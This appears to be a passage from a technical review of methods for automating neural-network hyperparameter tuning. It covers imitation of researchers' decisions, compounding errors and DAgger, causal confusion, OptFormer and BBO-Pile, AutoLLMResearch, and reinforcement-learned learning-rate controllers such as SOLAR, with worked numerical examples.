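The scoring rules have a serious limitation for a system that tunes training runs. The judge also rates whether the specific choices agree, but Gong and colleagues leave that rating out of the score because they consider increasing the batch size to 16 and increasing it to 32 "strategically the same research decision". This is sensible for predicting the course of a project, but in tuning, the decision is often only which of those values to use.

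Some of the worked examples in the judge's instructions have odd consequences. "Set batch size to 128" gets full marks when the researchers set it to 32. "Decrease batch size to 32" gets only 2 out of 4 when they increased it to 128, because the two operations are opposites. If the batch size had been 64 beforehand, both examples would compare an increase to 128 with a decrease to 32, and the score would depend on the wording. "Replace the optimizer" gets full marks when the real decision names AdamW. A model trained on this reward gains nothing by naming a value, so it may learn to be vague.

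Even a score that included the numbers would measure how closely a prediction matched the researchers' decision, not whether that decision improved the model. Suppose the researchers raised the learning rate, their model got worse, and they reversed the change a week later. Predicting that they would raise the rate gets 4 points, while predicting that they would lower it gets 2, even if lowering it would have worked. Several decisions may also be equally sensible, but the score treats only the recorded one as correct. An experienced researcher guessing a colleague's next decision may score far below 4, so it would be useful to measure how well they do.

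Gong and colleagues chose similarity because there is no settled way to measure how good an arbitrary research decision is. That is a fair reason for decisions such as which dataset to study. Hyperparameters are easier to evaluate because one can train a small network with each value and compare the validation losses, so a tuning system has less need for similarity as a proxy for quality.

### How small errors build up

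The ResearchTrails tests cover one decision at a time. The input always contains the researchers' own earlier decisions, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one. A controller in charge of a run has to continue from its own earlier decisions, including the bad ones. If it halves the learning rate too early, its next decision is about a run at half the usual rate. The logs may contain nothing similar, which makes another mistake more likely.

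Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for the worst case. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, and let ε be how often the imitator disagrees with the expert in situations from the expert's own runs. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then

imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

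With 100 decisions and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The largest possible total cost of 100 steps is also 100, so the formula guarantees nothing here.

The square arises because one mistake can ruin every later step. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1% at each step, and the first mistake ruins that step and all later ones. Over 100 steps, about 37 are ruined on average. If each mistake ruined only its own step, the average would be 1. When mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the expected number of ruined steps, because there are twice as many chances to make the first mistake and twice as many steps for it to ruin.

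Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It begins with ordinary behavioural cloning on the expert's runs. The imitator then controls some runs, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation that came up. DAgger adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new imitator on the combined set. Repeating this cycle gradually adds more of the situations that the imitator's own mistakes lead to. In early rounds the expert can also make some of the decisions, so that the runs do not all fail immediately.

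With DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in situations the imitator itself meets, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the 100 decisions with a 1% error rate lead to an extra cost of about 3 plus the constant. If a single error can ruin the rest of the run, u is close to T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain cloning. In training runs, however, an expert can often undo a bad decision by rolling back to a checkpoint, so the error mostly wastes the computation done since that checkpoint.

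The difficulty is that twenty rounds with one 100-decision run in each would require 2,000 answers from a researcher, many about runs that the imitator had already spoiled. This is conceivable for small networks but not for a model that takes months to train.

A language model can serve as the expert and can be asked for many more decisions than a person. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used a coding model with 30 billion weights to teach models with 4 and 8 billion. At each turn of a software problem, either the student or the teacher was picked at random to act, with the teacher picked less and less often. The teacher gave its preferred action at every turn, even when the student acted. The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher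 than with the best alternative method, which also trained the students on situations they had reached themselves. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts each task and the expert model finishes it. The same approach could work for tuning, but the student would be imitating an AI system rather than a researcher.

More recent theory gives a better result than the T² formula in some cases. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which Gong and colleagues also use. They proved that the gap between the imitator's and the expert's performance need grow only in proportion to T, as with DAgger, if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the imitator can represent the expert's policy exactly. Researchers' records are unlikely to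 meet these conditions, because two researchers with the same loss curve may act differently, and their choices often depend on information the imitator does not have. Foster and colleagues show that growth with T² is sometimes unavoidable when the expert's choices vary.

Numerical actions can make imitation even harder. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied actions that can take any value in a range, as a learning rate can. They constructed problems in which the imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though small disturbances to the system die away. This happens when the imitator is a smooth function from situations to actions, with no randomness or only simple added noise. Predicting several actions at once can help, and so can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.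 Nobody has shown that tuning a neural network behaves like these problems, but they are a reason to have an imitator choose from a short list, such as "halve", "keep" and "double", instead of producing a number directly.

### When past cuts predict the next cut

An imitator can also match the expert's choices for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with a network that learns to drive from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, the network can predict braking very accurately from a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. But when the network drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard hidden, the network has to learn from the road and drives well. De Haan and colleagues call the light a nuisance variable, which is something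 that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

Learning rates raise the same problem. Suppose a log covers 1,000 checks of the training curves, and the researcher halved the learning rate at 100 of them. The cuts came in 20 bursts of five, because each time the gradient norm rose it stayed high for five checks. An imitator that repeats the previous decision will be wrong only at the start of each burst and just after its end. It will make 40 errors in 1,000 checks, for 96% accuracy, and would do about as well on held-out logs.

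This imitator would be useless for controlling a new run. The run begins without a cut to the learning rate, so the imitator never makes one, however large the gradients become. If someone makes the first cut by hand, the imitator cuts again at every check, and after ten cuts the learning rate is less than a thousandth of its original value. The imitator would have done better to base its decisions on the gradient norm, but noisy readings of the norm might well predict the researcher's decisions less accurately than the previous decision does.

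De Haan and colleagues found this effect in experiments on simple control problems and video games. They trained some imitators with the expert's previous action in the input and others without it. The imitators given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but scored fewer points. De Haan and colleagues also cite a simulated driving experiment with the same pattern. A network that received the car's recent path predicted human driving more accurately than one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Prediction accuracy on held-out logs is therefore not enough to show that an imitator can control a system well.

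*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the version with past actions the "copycat problem". The obvious fix, removing past actions from the input, is awkward for tuning because the current learning rate also reveals how many cuts there have been, and because some decisions depend on past actions. For example, the K2-Horizon engineers went back to a much earlier checkpoint because repeated restarts from the latest one had failed.

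De Haan and colleagues instead search for the inputs that matter. Suppose a tuning log has five inputs (the loss, the gradient norm, the step number, the current learning rate and the previous decision), which form 32 possible subsets. They would train a single network, showing it a random subset each time and indicating which inputs are visible, so that it learns a policy for every subset. There are then two ways to find the right policy. One is to ask the expert about situations in which the policies disagree most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. The other is to let the policies control some runs and compare the results. On small training runs, policies that copy the previous decision would soon be identifiable by their poor validation losses. This second method uses the outcomes of runs, so it moves from pure imitation some way towards meta-training.

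*Learning an Adaptive Learning Rate Schedule* (2019) takes the second idea further. Its controller receives the previous learning rate as an input and multiplies it by a factor it selects, but it learns by reinforcement learning instead of from demonstrations, so training favors repeating a cut only if that improves the reward. Causal confusion remains unsolved for pure imitation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, reviews a series of fixes and finds that each was made for one form of the problem, with no evidence that any works for another. The exception is to keep asking the expert, as in DAgger, which works more generally but requires a lot of the expert's time.

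ResearchTrails is particularly prone to this problem because its model's only input is earlier decisions. If a researcher changed the batch size because the last run was too noisy, the input doesn't include that noise. The model can only learn which decisions tend to follow which others. The skills document's rule of predicting another change to whatever the researchers changed last is a good way to score on this task, but it is also close to what a copycat would do.

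### The missing records of numerical changes

As of December 2026, no published system clones the numerical changes people make while a network is training. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (Barsce, Palombarini and Martínez, 2021) combines behavioural cloning with hyperparameter tuning, but the demonstrations come from the system's own earlier episodes. In *AutoRL* (2026), a group of language-model agents watches a run, proposes interventions and records them. Those records could train an imitator, but it would imitate the agents rather than people. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) studies whether language models can predict the logged course of a training run, rather than the researcher's decisions.

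The closest public data on people's numerical choices are probably from Anand and colleagues, who released the 463 hyperparameter combinations their participants chose between runs and the resulting accuracies. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 375 examples, so 463 may be enough for an experiment. But all 463 are for the same network and images, so we could not tell whether an imitator trained on them had learned anything about tuning in general. OptFormer instead learns from the numerical records of tuning algorithms, which are much larger and include the result of each trial.

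## OptFormer and BBO-Pile: imitating tuning algorithms from records of past studies

Companies that train many models often run a tuning service. An engineer lists the hyperparameters and the allowed range for each. An algorithm proposes settings, the engineer's code trains a model with them and reports the result, and the algorithm uses that result to help choose the next settings. Each round is called a trial, and the whole series is called a study. Chen and Song (2022) report in *OptFormer*, a Google blog post, that the company used its own service, Vizier, more than 10 million times in five years.

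*Towards Learning Universal Hyperparameter Optimizers with Transformers* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes OptFormer, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on about 750,000 Vizier studies averaging 300 trials each. People set up these studies, but algorithms proposed the settings, so OptFormer imitates algorithms, unlike the ResearchTrails model, which imitates researchers. OptFormer also chooses settings only between runs, because each trial fixes its settings in advance and produces one number at the end.

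*Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) produced a fixed list of settings to try on any new task. The list clearly beat the default settings on a small language model, but it couldn't adapt to the results of earlier trials. Most earlier methods that did adapt could learn only from studies with exactly the same hyperparameters. Chen and colleagues removed this restriction by converting every study to text.

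### A study as a line of text

Suppose an engineer is tuning an image classifier. The learning rate can be anything from 0.000001 to 0.01, and the optimiser is either SGD (the basic update rule) or Adam (the forerunner of AdamW). After three trials, the study might look like this:

| Trial | Learning rate | Optimiser | Accuracy | As integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | SGD | 60% | 750, 0, 200 |
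| 2 | 0.0001 | Adam | 70% | 500, 1, 800 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | Adam | 65% | 250, 1, 500 |

The first integer, from 0 to 999, gives the learning rate's position in its range on a logarithmic scale, with each factor of ten covering 250 steps. The second integer is 0 for SGD and 1 for Adam. The third integer gives the accuracy on a scale where the worst result so far is 200 and the best is 800. Values above 800 let the model predict results better than any it has received.

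OptFormer receives a description of the study, which includes the task, the name of the tuning algorithm, and the name and range of each hyperparameter. The trials follow as one line, with a star before each result and a bar after it:

`750 0 * 200 | 500 1 * 800 | 250 1 * 500 |`

The model then continues the line one integer at a time. It gives a probability to each of the 1,000 possible learning rates and draws one, for example 625, which stands for about 0.0003. It then draws the optimiser, for example 1, which stands for Adam, and gives a probability to each possible accuracy. The engineer trains the classifier with Adam at 0.0003 and adds the real accuracy to the line. If that is 75%, it is now recorded as 800, and the 70% from the second trial drops to 600.

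OptFormer is trained as in behavioural cloning, except that the penalty covers the results as well as the choices, so it learns to predict both what a tuning algorithm would try next and how well that choice would work.

### Why imitation alone doesn't beat the original

Suppose the recorded algorithm, across many similar studies, chose a learning rate of 0.001 in 80% of cases and 0.0003 in the other 20%. A perfectly trained imitator would choose them in the same proportions, even if 0.0003 nearly always gave the better model. Chen and colleagues therefore say the imitating policy can at best match the original.

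The researchers tested the imitation on artificial problems with seven tuning algorithms, from random search to Vizier's own method. Each training study for this test named the algorithm that produced it, so changing the name in the description changed which algorithm OptFormer imitated. OptFormer matched most of them very closely over 100 trials. When imitating Vizier's method, the most complicated of the seven, it did slightly worse than the original on one type of problem. Most of Vizier's real studies don't name their algorithm, so with those the model had to learn from an unlabelled mixture.

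To improve on the original, Chen and colleagues also used the predicted results. They drew 100 proposals from the imitating policy and ranked them by expected improvement, a standard measure in Bayesian optimisation:

expected improvement = average of max(y − y*, 0)

Here y is the result of the proposed trial, y* is the best result so far, and the average is over the model's predicted probabilities for y. A result below y* counts as zero rather than as a negative value, because the engineer can still use the earlier setting.

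In the example, y* is 70%. Suppose the model predicts that Adam at 0.0003 has a 50% chance of reaching 69%, a 30% chance of 71% and a 20% chance of 72%. Its expected improvement is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 percentage points. A second proposal, very close to the best setting so far, would almost certainly reach 70.5%, so its expected improvement is 0.5 points. The first proposal ranks higher, although its average predicted accuracy is lower (70.2% against 70.5%). Expected improvement favours uncertain settings that might turn out well.

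The ranking can only help if the predictions are good. Chen and colleagues compared OptFormer's predictions with those of a Gaussian process, the statistical model that Bayesian optimisation normally uses. On Google's data, OptFormer's predicted probabilities were off by 1.1 percentage points on average, against 5.3 for the Gaussian process. OptFormer had learned from hundreds of thousands of studies how results tend to depend on settings, while the Gaussian process had only the current study and some general assumptions. Removing the task description and the names and ranges of the hyperparameters hardly affected the imitation, but it made the ranked version significantly worse, apparently because a label such as "learning rate" helps the model predict a setting's effect.

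On 16 test studies from Google, the imitating policy did worse than Vizier over 100 trials, while the version with ranking beat Vizier and every other method tested. The same was true on 86 tasks from HPO-B, a public collection of tuning results. Ranking random proposals by expected improvement worked better than plain random search, but ranking OptFormer's proposals worked better still.

Most of these tests used functions fitted to old tuning records instead of training models. These functions always return the same value for the same settings, whereas two real training runs with them usually differ a little. In one test with real training, OptFormer tuned the learning-rate schedule of an image classifier and did about as well as Vizier or better. That is encouraging, but it covers only one task of modest size.

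### Planning with imagined trials

Expected improvement measures only the gain from the next trial, so it ignores how that trial could help in choosing later ones. Dery, Friesen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer*, tried to account for later trials too. OptFormer predicts both settings and results, so it can continue a study with simulated trials.

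They drew 100 proposals and extended each into a series of five imagined trials. They kept the 50 series with the best imagined results, took the best setting from each, and chose among those settings by expected improvement. This gave modest gains over the original method on Google's data but little gain on artificial problems. They also tried summing the expected improvement over each whole series and averaging the sums over 64 series per proposal, but this didn't help further.

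Imagined series of two to five trials worked best, and series of ten made the choices worse. Each imagined result becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so errors build up, as they do when an imitator controls a run. The gains may come more from variety than from planning, since Dery and colleagues note that the imagined series produced a more diverse set of settings to choose from.

### BBO-Pile: an open set of tuning records

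Google did not release its Vizier studies, so other researchers could not repeat the main OptFormer experiment. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public alternative called BBO-Pile. The team ran each of six tuning algorithms 30 times on each of 3,095 tasks, producing 557,100 studies of 100 trials each. As in the Vizier data, algorithms rather than people chose the settings. The team looked up or estimated each result from existing records, which kept the computation to about 50,000 CPU hours.

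The six algorithms behave quite differently. The table shows how often each original algorithm picked one of the best 10% of available settings on two of the tasks.

| Tuning algorithm | How it chooses the next trial | Small regression network | Image network design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | At random | 9% | 10% |
| TPE | Compares where good and bad past settings lie | 19% | 43% |
| BORE | Trains a classifier to recognise good settings | 64% | 72% |
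| CQR | Predicts a range of results for each setting and samples from it | 77% | 80% |
| HEBO | Balances several criteria, using a Gaussian process | 84% | 49% |
| REA | Makes small changes to good settings and drops the oldest | 66% | 66% |

HEBO had the highest share on the first task but only the fourth highest on the second. A model that imitates one algorithm will presumably inherit that algorithm's weaknesses, and it does not learn from its training which algorithm suits a new task.

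Klein and colleagues trained transformers with between 2 and 80 million weights. Given the name of an algorithm, the largest model usually came close to that algorithm's results throughout the 100 trials. It did so on new tasks with familiar hyperparameters and on a new set of hyperparameters from TabRepo, a collection of results for models of tabular data. Even the smallest model captured the main differences between random search and CQR, although on one task it was noticeably behind the real CQR in the early trials. Training on more than a billion tokens improved the results little further.

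They also compared the settings that the model and the original algorithm proposed. They gave both the same 40 past trials, drew 500 proposals from each, and plotted the distribution of every hyperparameter. The distributions grew more alike as the model trained. But this comparison treats each hyperparameter separately, so it could miss a serious error. Suppose the original always pairs a high learning rate with a large batch and a low rate with a small one, half the time each. A model that combined them at random would match both distributions, yet half its proposals would be pairs that the original never makes. The comparison of results over full studies is therefore stronger evidence.

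The match was weaker in three cases. The first was mathematical test functions unlike those in the training data. The second was a new family of tasks, tuning a forecasting network called DeepAR, where the model took a different path but ended with similar results. The third, PD1, is the most relevant to training neural networks. Models of every size had difficulty with its 23 network-tuning tasks, which make up less than 1% of BBO-Pile, while TabRepo and HPO-B account for 91%. More varied data might help, but nobody has tested that yet.

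Copying an algorithm that anyone can already run is not very useful in itself. The 80-million-weight model proposes settings about twice as fast as CQR, but saving half a second hardly matters when each trial trains a network. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their models are "bounded by the performance of the original optimizers" and suggest further training to go beyond them. The model predicts both settings and results, so OptFormer's ranking step would be an obvious first thing to try.

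### AutoLLMResearch: from cheap experiments to expensive ones

Running a hundred trials is impractical when each one trains a large language model, so researchers usually experiment on small models and then guess what will work on a bigger one. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights as agents that do the same, with one to five trials per task. The prompt describes the task and lists the best settings from experiments that used less compute. The agent reasons in text, proposes a configuration and receives its result.

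The results come from a table of completed runs, which together took more than a million GPU-hours, so each trial takes only seconds. The agent practised on small and medium experiments and then faced larger ones:

| What the agent chooses | Practice experiments | Test experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Medium GPT-2-style models | Large GPT-2-style models |
| Learning rate and batch size for pretraining | 60 to 537 million weights, 2 to 8 billion tokens | 215 to 537 million weights, 20 to 100 billion tokens |
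| Settings for reinforcement learning of a language model | 256 training examples | 768 or 1,536 examples from other datasets |
| Mixture of training data | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |

In the first of two training stages, Guo and colleagues trained the agent to imitate its own attempts that had found the best configuration. When every attempt at a task failed, they made a demonstration from the best one by cutting off its end, showing a language model the right answer, and having it write reasoning to fit that answer. The demonstrations therefore come from AI systems.

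The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward for a budget of T trials of

reward = −(total shortfall from the best configuration) / (T × gap between best and worst)

Suppose the best configuration scores 80% and the worst 50%. An agent whose three trials score 74%, 77% and 80% falls short by 6, 3 and 0 points, so its reward is −9/90, or −0.1. An agent that scores 50%, 53% and 80% gets −57/90, or about −0.63. Repeated or invalid proposals receive the minimum reward of −1.

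The final test counts only the best configuration found, so both of these agents would get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues chose the stricter reward to avoid reinforcing lucky finds. But this reward also discourages a poor but informative first trial, which a researcher might well want if it led to a better final choice.

The test score is regret, which is 0 for the best performance and 1 for the worst. The 4-billion-weight agent averaged 0.247 before training, 0.144 after imitation alone, 0.190 after reinforcement learning alone, and 0.035 after both. It did better than random search, earlier meta-trained tuners, and larger language models from 2025, including GPT-5, that were prompted but not specially trained.

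Some of the improvement came from following instructions better. The untrained agent used only about 80% of its trials on distinct configurations, and wasting one trial matters when there are at most five. But reinforcement learning alone raised that share to 95% and still left regret at 0.190, so following instructions better cannot explain most of the final improvement.

It is less clear what the agent learned about tuning. In one example, it had to choose a learning rate for a model with 537 million weights. In its smaller experiments, the best rates had been 0.00195 at 268 million weights and 0.00069 at 429 million. It reasoned that the new rate should lie between these two, and chose 0.00195. But the new model was larger than both, so the trend it described points to a rate below 0.00069. Its choice was still 0.67% better than the untrained agent's choice of 0.0055. The agent's written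 reasoning is therefore not a reliable guide to why its choices work.

In the network design task, the trained agent picked the middle of three widths, a sensible compromise between accuracy and computation. Guo and colleagues take this as a general principle that carried over from medium models to large ones. But a habit of choosing the middle option would produce the same answer, and would work only when the middle option happened to be a good one.

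They also tested what happens when small experiments are misleading, by training the agent only on reinforcement-learning experiments whose best settings were the worst ones at test time. Its performance fell, but less than that of NAP, an earlier meta-trained tuner, whose regret rose to about 0.43. The agent recovered quickly when they added some less misleading experiments. Small experiments can mislead in practice because the best learning rate often changes with model size, but the largest models pretrained in the test had only about half a billion weights.

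The table of completed runs makes this kind of training practical, but it limits what an agent can learn. Each entry gives the outcome of a run whose settings were fixed at the start, so the table cannot show what would have happened if the learning rate had changed halfway through. To learn to intervene during a run, a system has to train on runs that it can change.

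## Controllers of learning rate and batch size trained by reinforcement learning

Learning to change settings during a run is an example of what Adriaensen and colleagues call automated dynamic algorithm configuration. The aim is to find a policy that works well on average over a family of tasks. *DACBench* (2021), a library of test problems, writes such a policy as

π: S × I → Λ

where S is the set of states the algorithm can be in, I is the set of tasks, and Λ is the set of possible settings. A policy that ignores the state picks a setting for each task and keeps it. The same setting can have different effects on different tasks, so the state has to contain enough information to separate the cases. A policy can learn offline, in a practice phase before anyone uses it, or online, during the run it is meant to improve.

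Simple alternatives to these controllers perform fairly well. *Revisiting Learning Rate Control* (Henheik, Eimer and Lindauer, 2025) compared eight ways of choosing a learning rate, but left out dynamic configuration because no standard tools existed for it. On three image tasks, the Adam optimiser's default learning rate came second overall, ahead of an automatic search with a budget of 50 trials. On a language model, most methods deteriorated partway through the run, and the two that kept improving had not stood out on earlier tasks. A method's good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

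### Learning to change settings instead of weights

Most earlier learned optimisers computed every weight update themselves and worked poorly on tasks unlike those they were trained on. In *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers*, Almeida, Winter and colleagues (2021) instead trained a small recurrent network to adjust the settings of a hand-designed optimiser, which computed the updates. The network carried a memory from one decision to the next and made between 2 and 128 decisions in each practice run. The number of decisions doesn't depend on the number of training steps, so one decision can cover ten steps or ten thousand.

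The team, at OpenAI, designed the controller's inputs to look similar on small and large tasks. A loss of 2.5 may be excellent on one task and terrible on another, so the controller mostly received quantities without units. These included the ratio of training loss to validation loss, the share of gradients the optimiser had clipped, and the fraction of the run completed. It received losses as percentiles of a bell curve fitted to earlier values from the same run. If the validation loss has averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a new loss of 2.8 becomes 0.16. A loss of 0.28 also becomes 0.16 in a run that has averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

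The actions were relative too. The controller could multiply the learning rate by 0.5, 0.707, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.414 or 2. The software multiplied the starting learning rate of each practice run by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and didn't give the controller the resulting value. The controller therefore couldn't memorise a good learning rate and had to respond to how training was going. Many of the other settings had no option to leave the value unchanged, which forced the controller to keep experimenting.

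The controller could also save the run to one of three checkpoints, load a checkpoint, or swap the current state with a saved one. It learned to go back to a checkpoint when a run diverged, especially after a very unstable start, much as the OPT engineers did by hand. It did not learn any more elaborate use of checkpoints.

The reward had to be comparable across tasks with very different losses. For each practice task, Almeida and colleagues ran a baseline from the same starting weights and fitted a power law to its loss curve. The baseline's worst loss scored 0 and its best scored 1. Lower losses scored above 1, by an amount that depended on how difficult further improvement was. A 0.1 drop in loss would therefore add more to the score where the baseline had nearly levelled off than where its loss was still falling quickly. An averaged copy of the controller produced the baseline, so the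 standard rose as the controller improved.

The objective was the loss at the end of the run, which avoids the bias of judging a change too early. In later tests, the controlled runs often had a higher loss partway through than they could have reached by then, but did better at the end.

The practice tasks were small: simple images, binary addition, sentiment classification and language modelling on simple datasets. They took an average of 170 seconds each. The controller practised on up to 244,000 of them, using slightly under 512 GPU-days. The team then tried it on larger tasks without adjusting it:

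| Task | Baseline | Controller | Controller, half the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large language model (perplexity, lower is better) | 45.6 | 32.5 | 46.1 |
| ResNet-18 image classifier (accuracy) | 67.3% | 68.9% | 67.2% |
| ResNet-50 image classifier (accuracy) | 71.4% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| NeuMF, a deep recommendation model (hit ratio) | 0.658 | 0.671 | not tested |
| GMF, a shallow recommendation model (hit ratio) | 0.640 | 0.555 | not tested |

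The baseline for the first three was AdamW with a tuned learning rate and schedule. The controller nearly matched or beat this baseline in half the steps, although its practice tasks included no ResNets and no model close to GPT2-Large in size. But AdamW is a weak choice for ResNets. The basic update rule, when well tuned, reached 74.7% on ResNet-50, and an older version of the controller that could adjust that rule reached 75.5%. GMF was the only task the team found where the controller did worse than the baseline. The team suspects the controller had specialised in deep networks, since GMF has no hidden layers of the usual kind.

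Their best-known result is a 2.5-fold speedup on language models that took up to 300 GPU-days to train, about 150,000 times as long as an average practice task. The team did not run a controller during that training because connecting one to the distributed training software would have been complicated. Instead, they ran a controller once on the smaller GPT2-Large task, recorded its settings, and replayed them as a fixed schedule. The result shows that a schedule found on one model can help much larger ones, but not whether a controller can respond to events in a large run.

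Replaying a recorded schedule also seemed to keep most of the benefit on smaller tasks. A controller trained only on 28-by-28-pixel images reached a perplexity of 40.9 on GPT2-Large, better than tuned AdamW. Both results suggest that much of what these controllers learned was a good general-purpose schedule, and that adapting to the individual run mattered less.

### Copying and perturbing parallel runs

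*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) found schedules without training a controller. The method trains many copies of a network at once with different settings. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of a copy that is doing badly with those of a better one, changes the settings slightly at random, and continues training. For example, if the copy with a learning rate of 0.001 is ahead after 1,000 steps, a weaker copy gets its weights and continues at 0.0012 or 0.0008. The sequence of settings that led to the best final network forms a schedule.

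The comparison can use any measure the researcher cares about, even one with no gradient. In machine translation, Jaderberg and colleagues selected copies by BLEU, a score for translation quality, and matched or beat heavily tuned schedules. The process takes about as long as one training run but needs enough hardware for all the copies.

The weakness of population-based training is that it selects whichever copy is currently performing best. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run, and argues that greedy selection therefore makes population-based training perform worse than these schedules. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) also treats this greediness as a key weakness. Population-based training also carries nothing over to the next task, so it falls outside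 the definition that Adriaensen and colleagues use.

### SOLAR: corrections to an existing schedule

*SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for pretraining language models. The controller keeps an ordinary learning-rate schedule, usually cosine, and learns only how far to depart from it. It sets a separate learning rate for each parameter group, which in most of the paper's models is a single matrix or vector of weights. A model with 130 million weights has 111 such groups.

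At every step, the controller receives ten numbers for each group. Four describe the whole run: the fraction completed, the logarithm of the loss, how much the loss has recently fluctuated, and the gap between a short and a long running average of the loss. The other six describe the group: its scheduled learning rate, the size of its gradient, the latest change in that size, the size of its weights, its depth in the network, and the controller's previous action. One small network processes all the groups in turn and outputs an action a between −1 and 1 for each. The new learning rate is

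learning rate = base rate × exp(αa)

with α = 1.3 for most of the run. The rate can therefore range from 0.27 to 3.7 times its scheduled value. Suppose the schedule gives 0.001. A group with a = 0.5 gets 0.001 × exp(0.65), or about 0.0019, while a group with a = −0.5 gets about 0.0005. During the first tenth of the run, α rises gradually from zero, which limits the damage an untrained controller can do.

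The next step's calculation starts again from the schedule, so if a is then 0, the group returns to its scheduled rate, whatever the previous action was. In Almeida and colleagues' scheme, changes accumulate, so ten successive increases of 10% leave the learning rate 2.6 times as high until later actions reverse them. Shang and colleagues compared the two designs on the 130-million-weight model, using a single action for the whole network. The version with accumulating changes finished at a perplexity of 27.09, worse than the plain cosine schedule's 24.5. The version tied to the schedule reached 23.74.

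### The reward and the return to a checkpoint

The controller learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. For each group, the reward after a step is

20 × ln(previous loss / new loss) + 2 × (average loss − new loss) / average loss − (gradient norm / average gradient norm − 1)

where the averages are running averages. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.97, the first term is 0.20. If the average loss is 3.03, the second term is 0.04. If the group's gradient norm is 10% below its average, the last part adds 0.10, for a total of 0.34. A gradient norm more than three times its average costs an extra 20.

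The first term is a sensible proxy in that adding up the rewards from a whole run cancels the intermediate losses, leaving only the first and last. But the controller discounts rewards with γ = 0.99, so gains more than about 500 steps ahead hardly count, and even the shortest runs last 11,000 steps. Such a short horizon would normally favor lowering the learning rate too soon. The base schedule probably limits this, because the controller can't lower a rate below 27% of its scheduled value. *PILOT* (2026) has an even shorter horizon. It updates a small policy after each step, using an estimate of how the last weight update affected the next loss.

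The last term of the reward favors small gradients only to keep training stable. Removing this term raised the final perplexity by 0.30, and the loss spiked badly in one of two runs. Removing the first term raised perplexity by 1.94.

If the loss exceeds 1.5 times its running average, training stops. The software deducts 100 from the reward, updates the controller, and returns the run to its last safe checkpoint. The rollback restores the weights, the optimiser's state and the position in the data, but keeps the controller's update so that the failure affects its later choices. In a stress test with α raised to 1.8, the run recovered and finished normally.

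None of the main runs triggered a rollback, so they don't show how well rollback works in ordinary training. The threshold is also very high for large runs, since one clear spike in the K2-Horizon flagship raised the loss by only 20%. Training can fail slowly without crossing the threshold. In another stress test, the version with accumulating changes drifted until the average learning rate was 5.7 times the scheduled one, and it finished at a perplexity of 79.58 without a spike.

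### Results against tuned schedules

The table gives perplexity on held-out web text after training with AdamW. For both fixed schedules, Shang and colleagues searched over the peak learning rate and one other setting at each model size.

| Method | 60M weights | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 30.49 | 24.52 | 18.31 | 16.52 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 29.80 | 23.96 | 18.75 | 16.29 |
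| SOLAR, learning during the run | 28.92 | 22.79 | 17.23 | 14.83 |
| SOLAR, trained at 60M and then frozen | not tested | 22.41 | 17.37 | 14.63 |

At a billion weights, lowering perplexity from 16.29 to 14.83 corresponds to reducing the average loss per token from about 2.79 to 2.70. The online controller added 1.2% to the total training time. These figures come from one random seed, but repeated runs agreed closely, including a second pair of runs at a billion weights. The search tried only seven peak learning rates, so a finer search might have helped the fixed schedules a little. It probably wouldn't have closed the gap at 130 million weights, where halving the peak rate chosen for the cosine schedule raised perplexity by only 0.5 points and doubling it made training diverge.

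Most of SOLAR's advantage over the better fixed schedule at that size comes from correcting each parameter group separately. A single learned correction for the whole network beat warmup-stable-decay by only about 0.3, and separate corrections for 111 groups gained another 0.87. A person could not make 111 choices at every step, so SOLAR's advantage is weak evidence about whether people set the overall learning rate badly.

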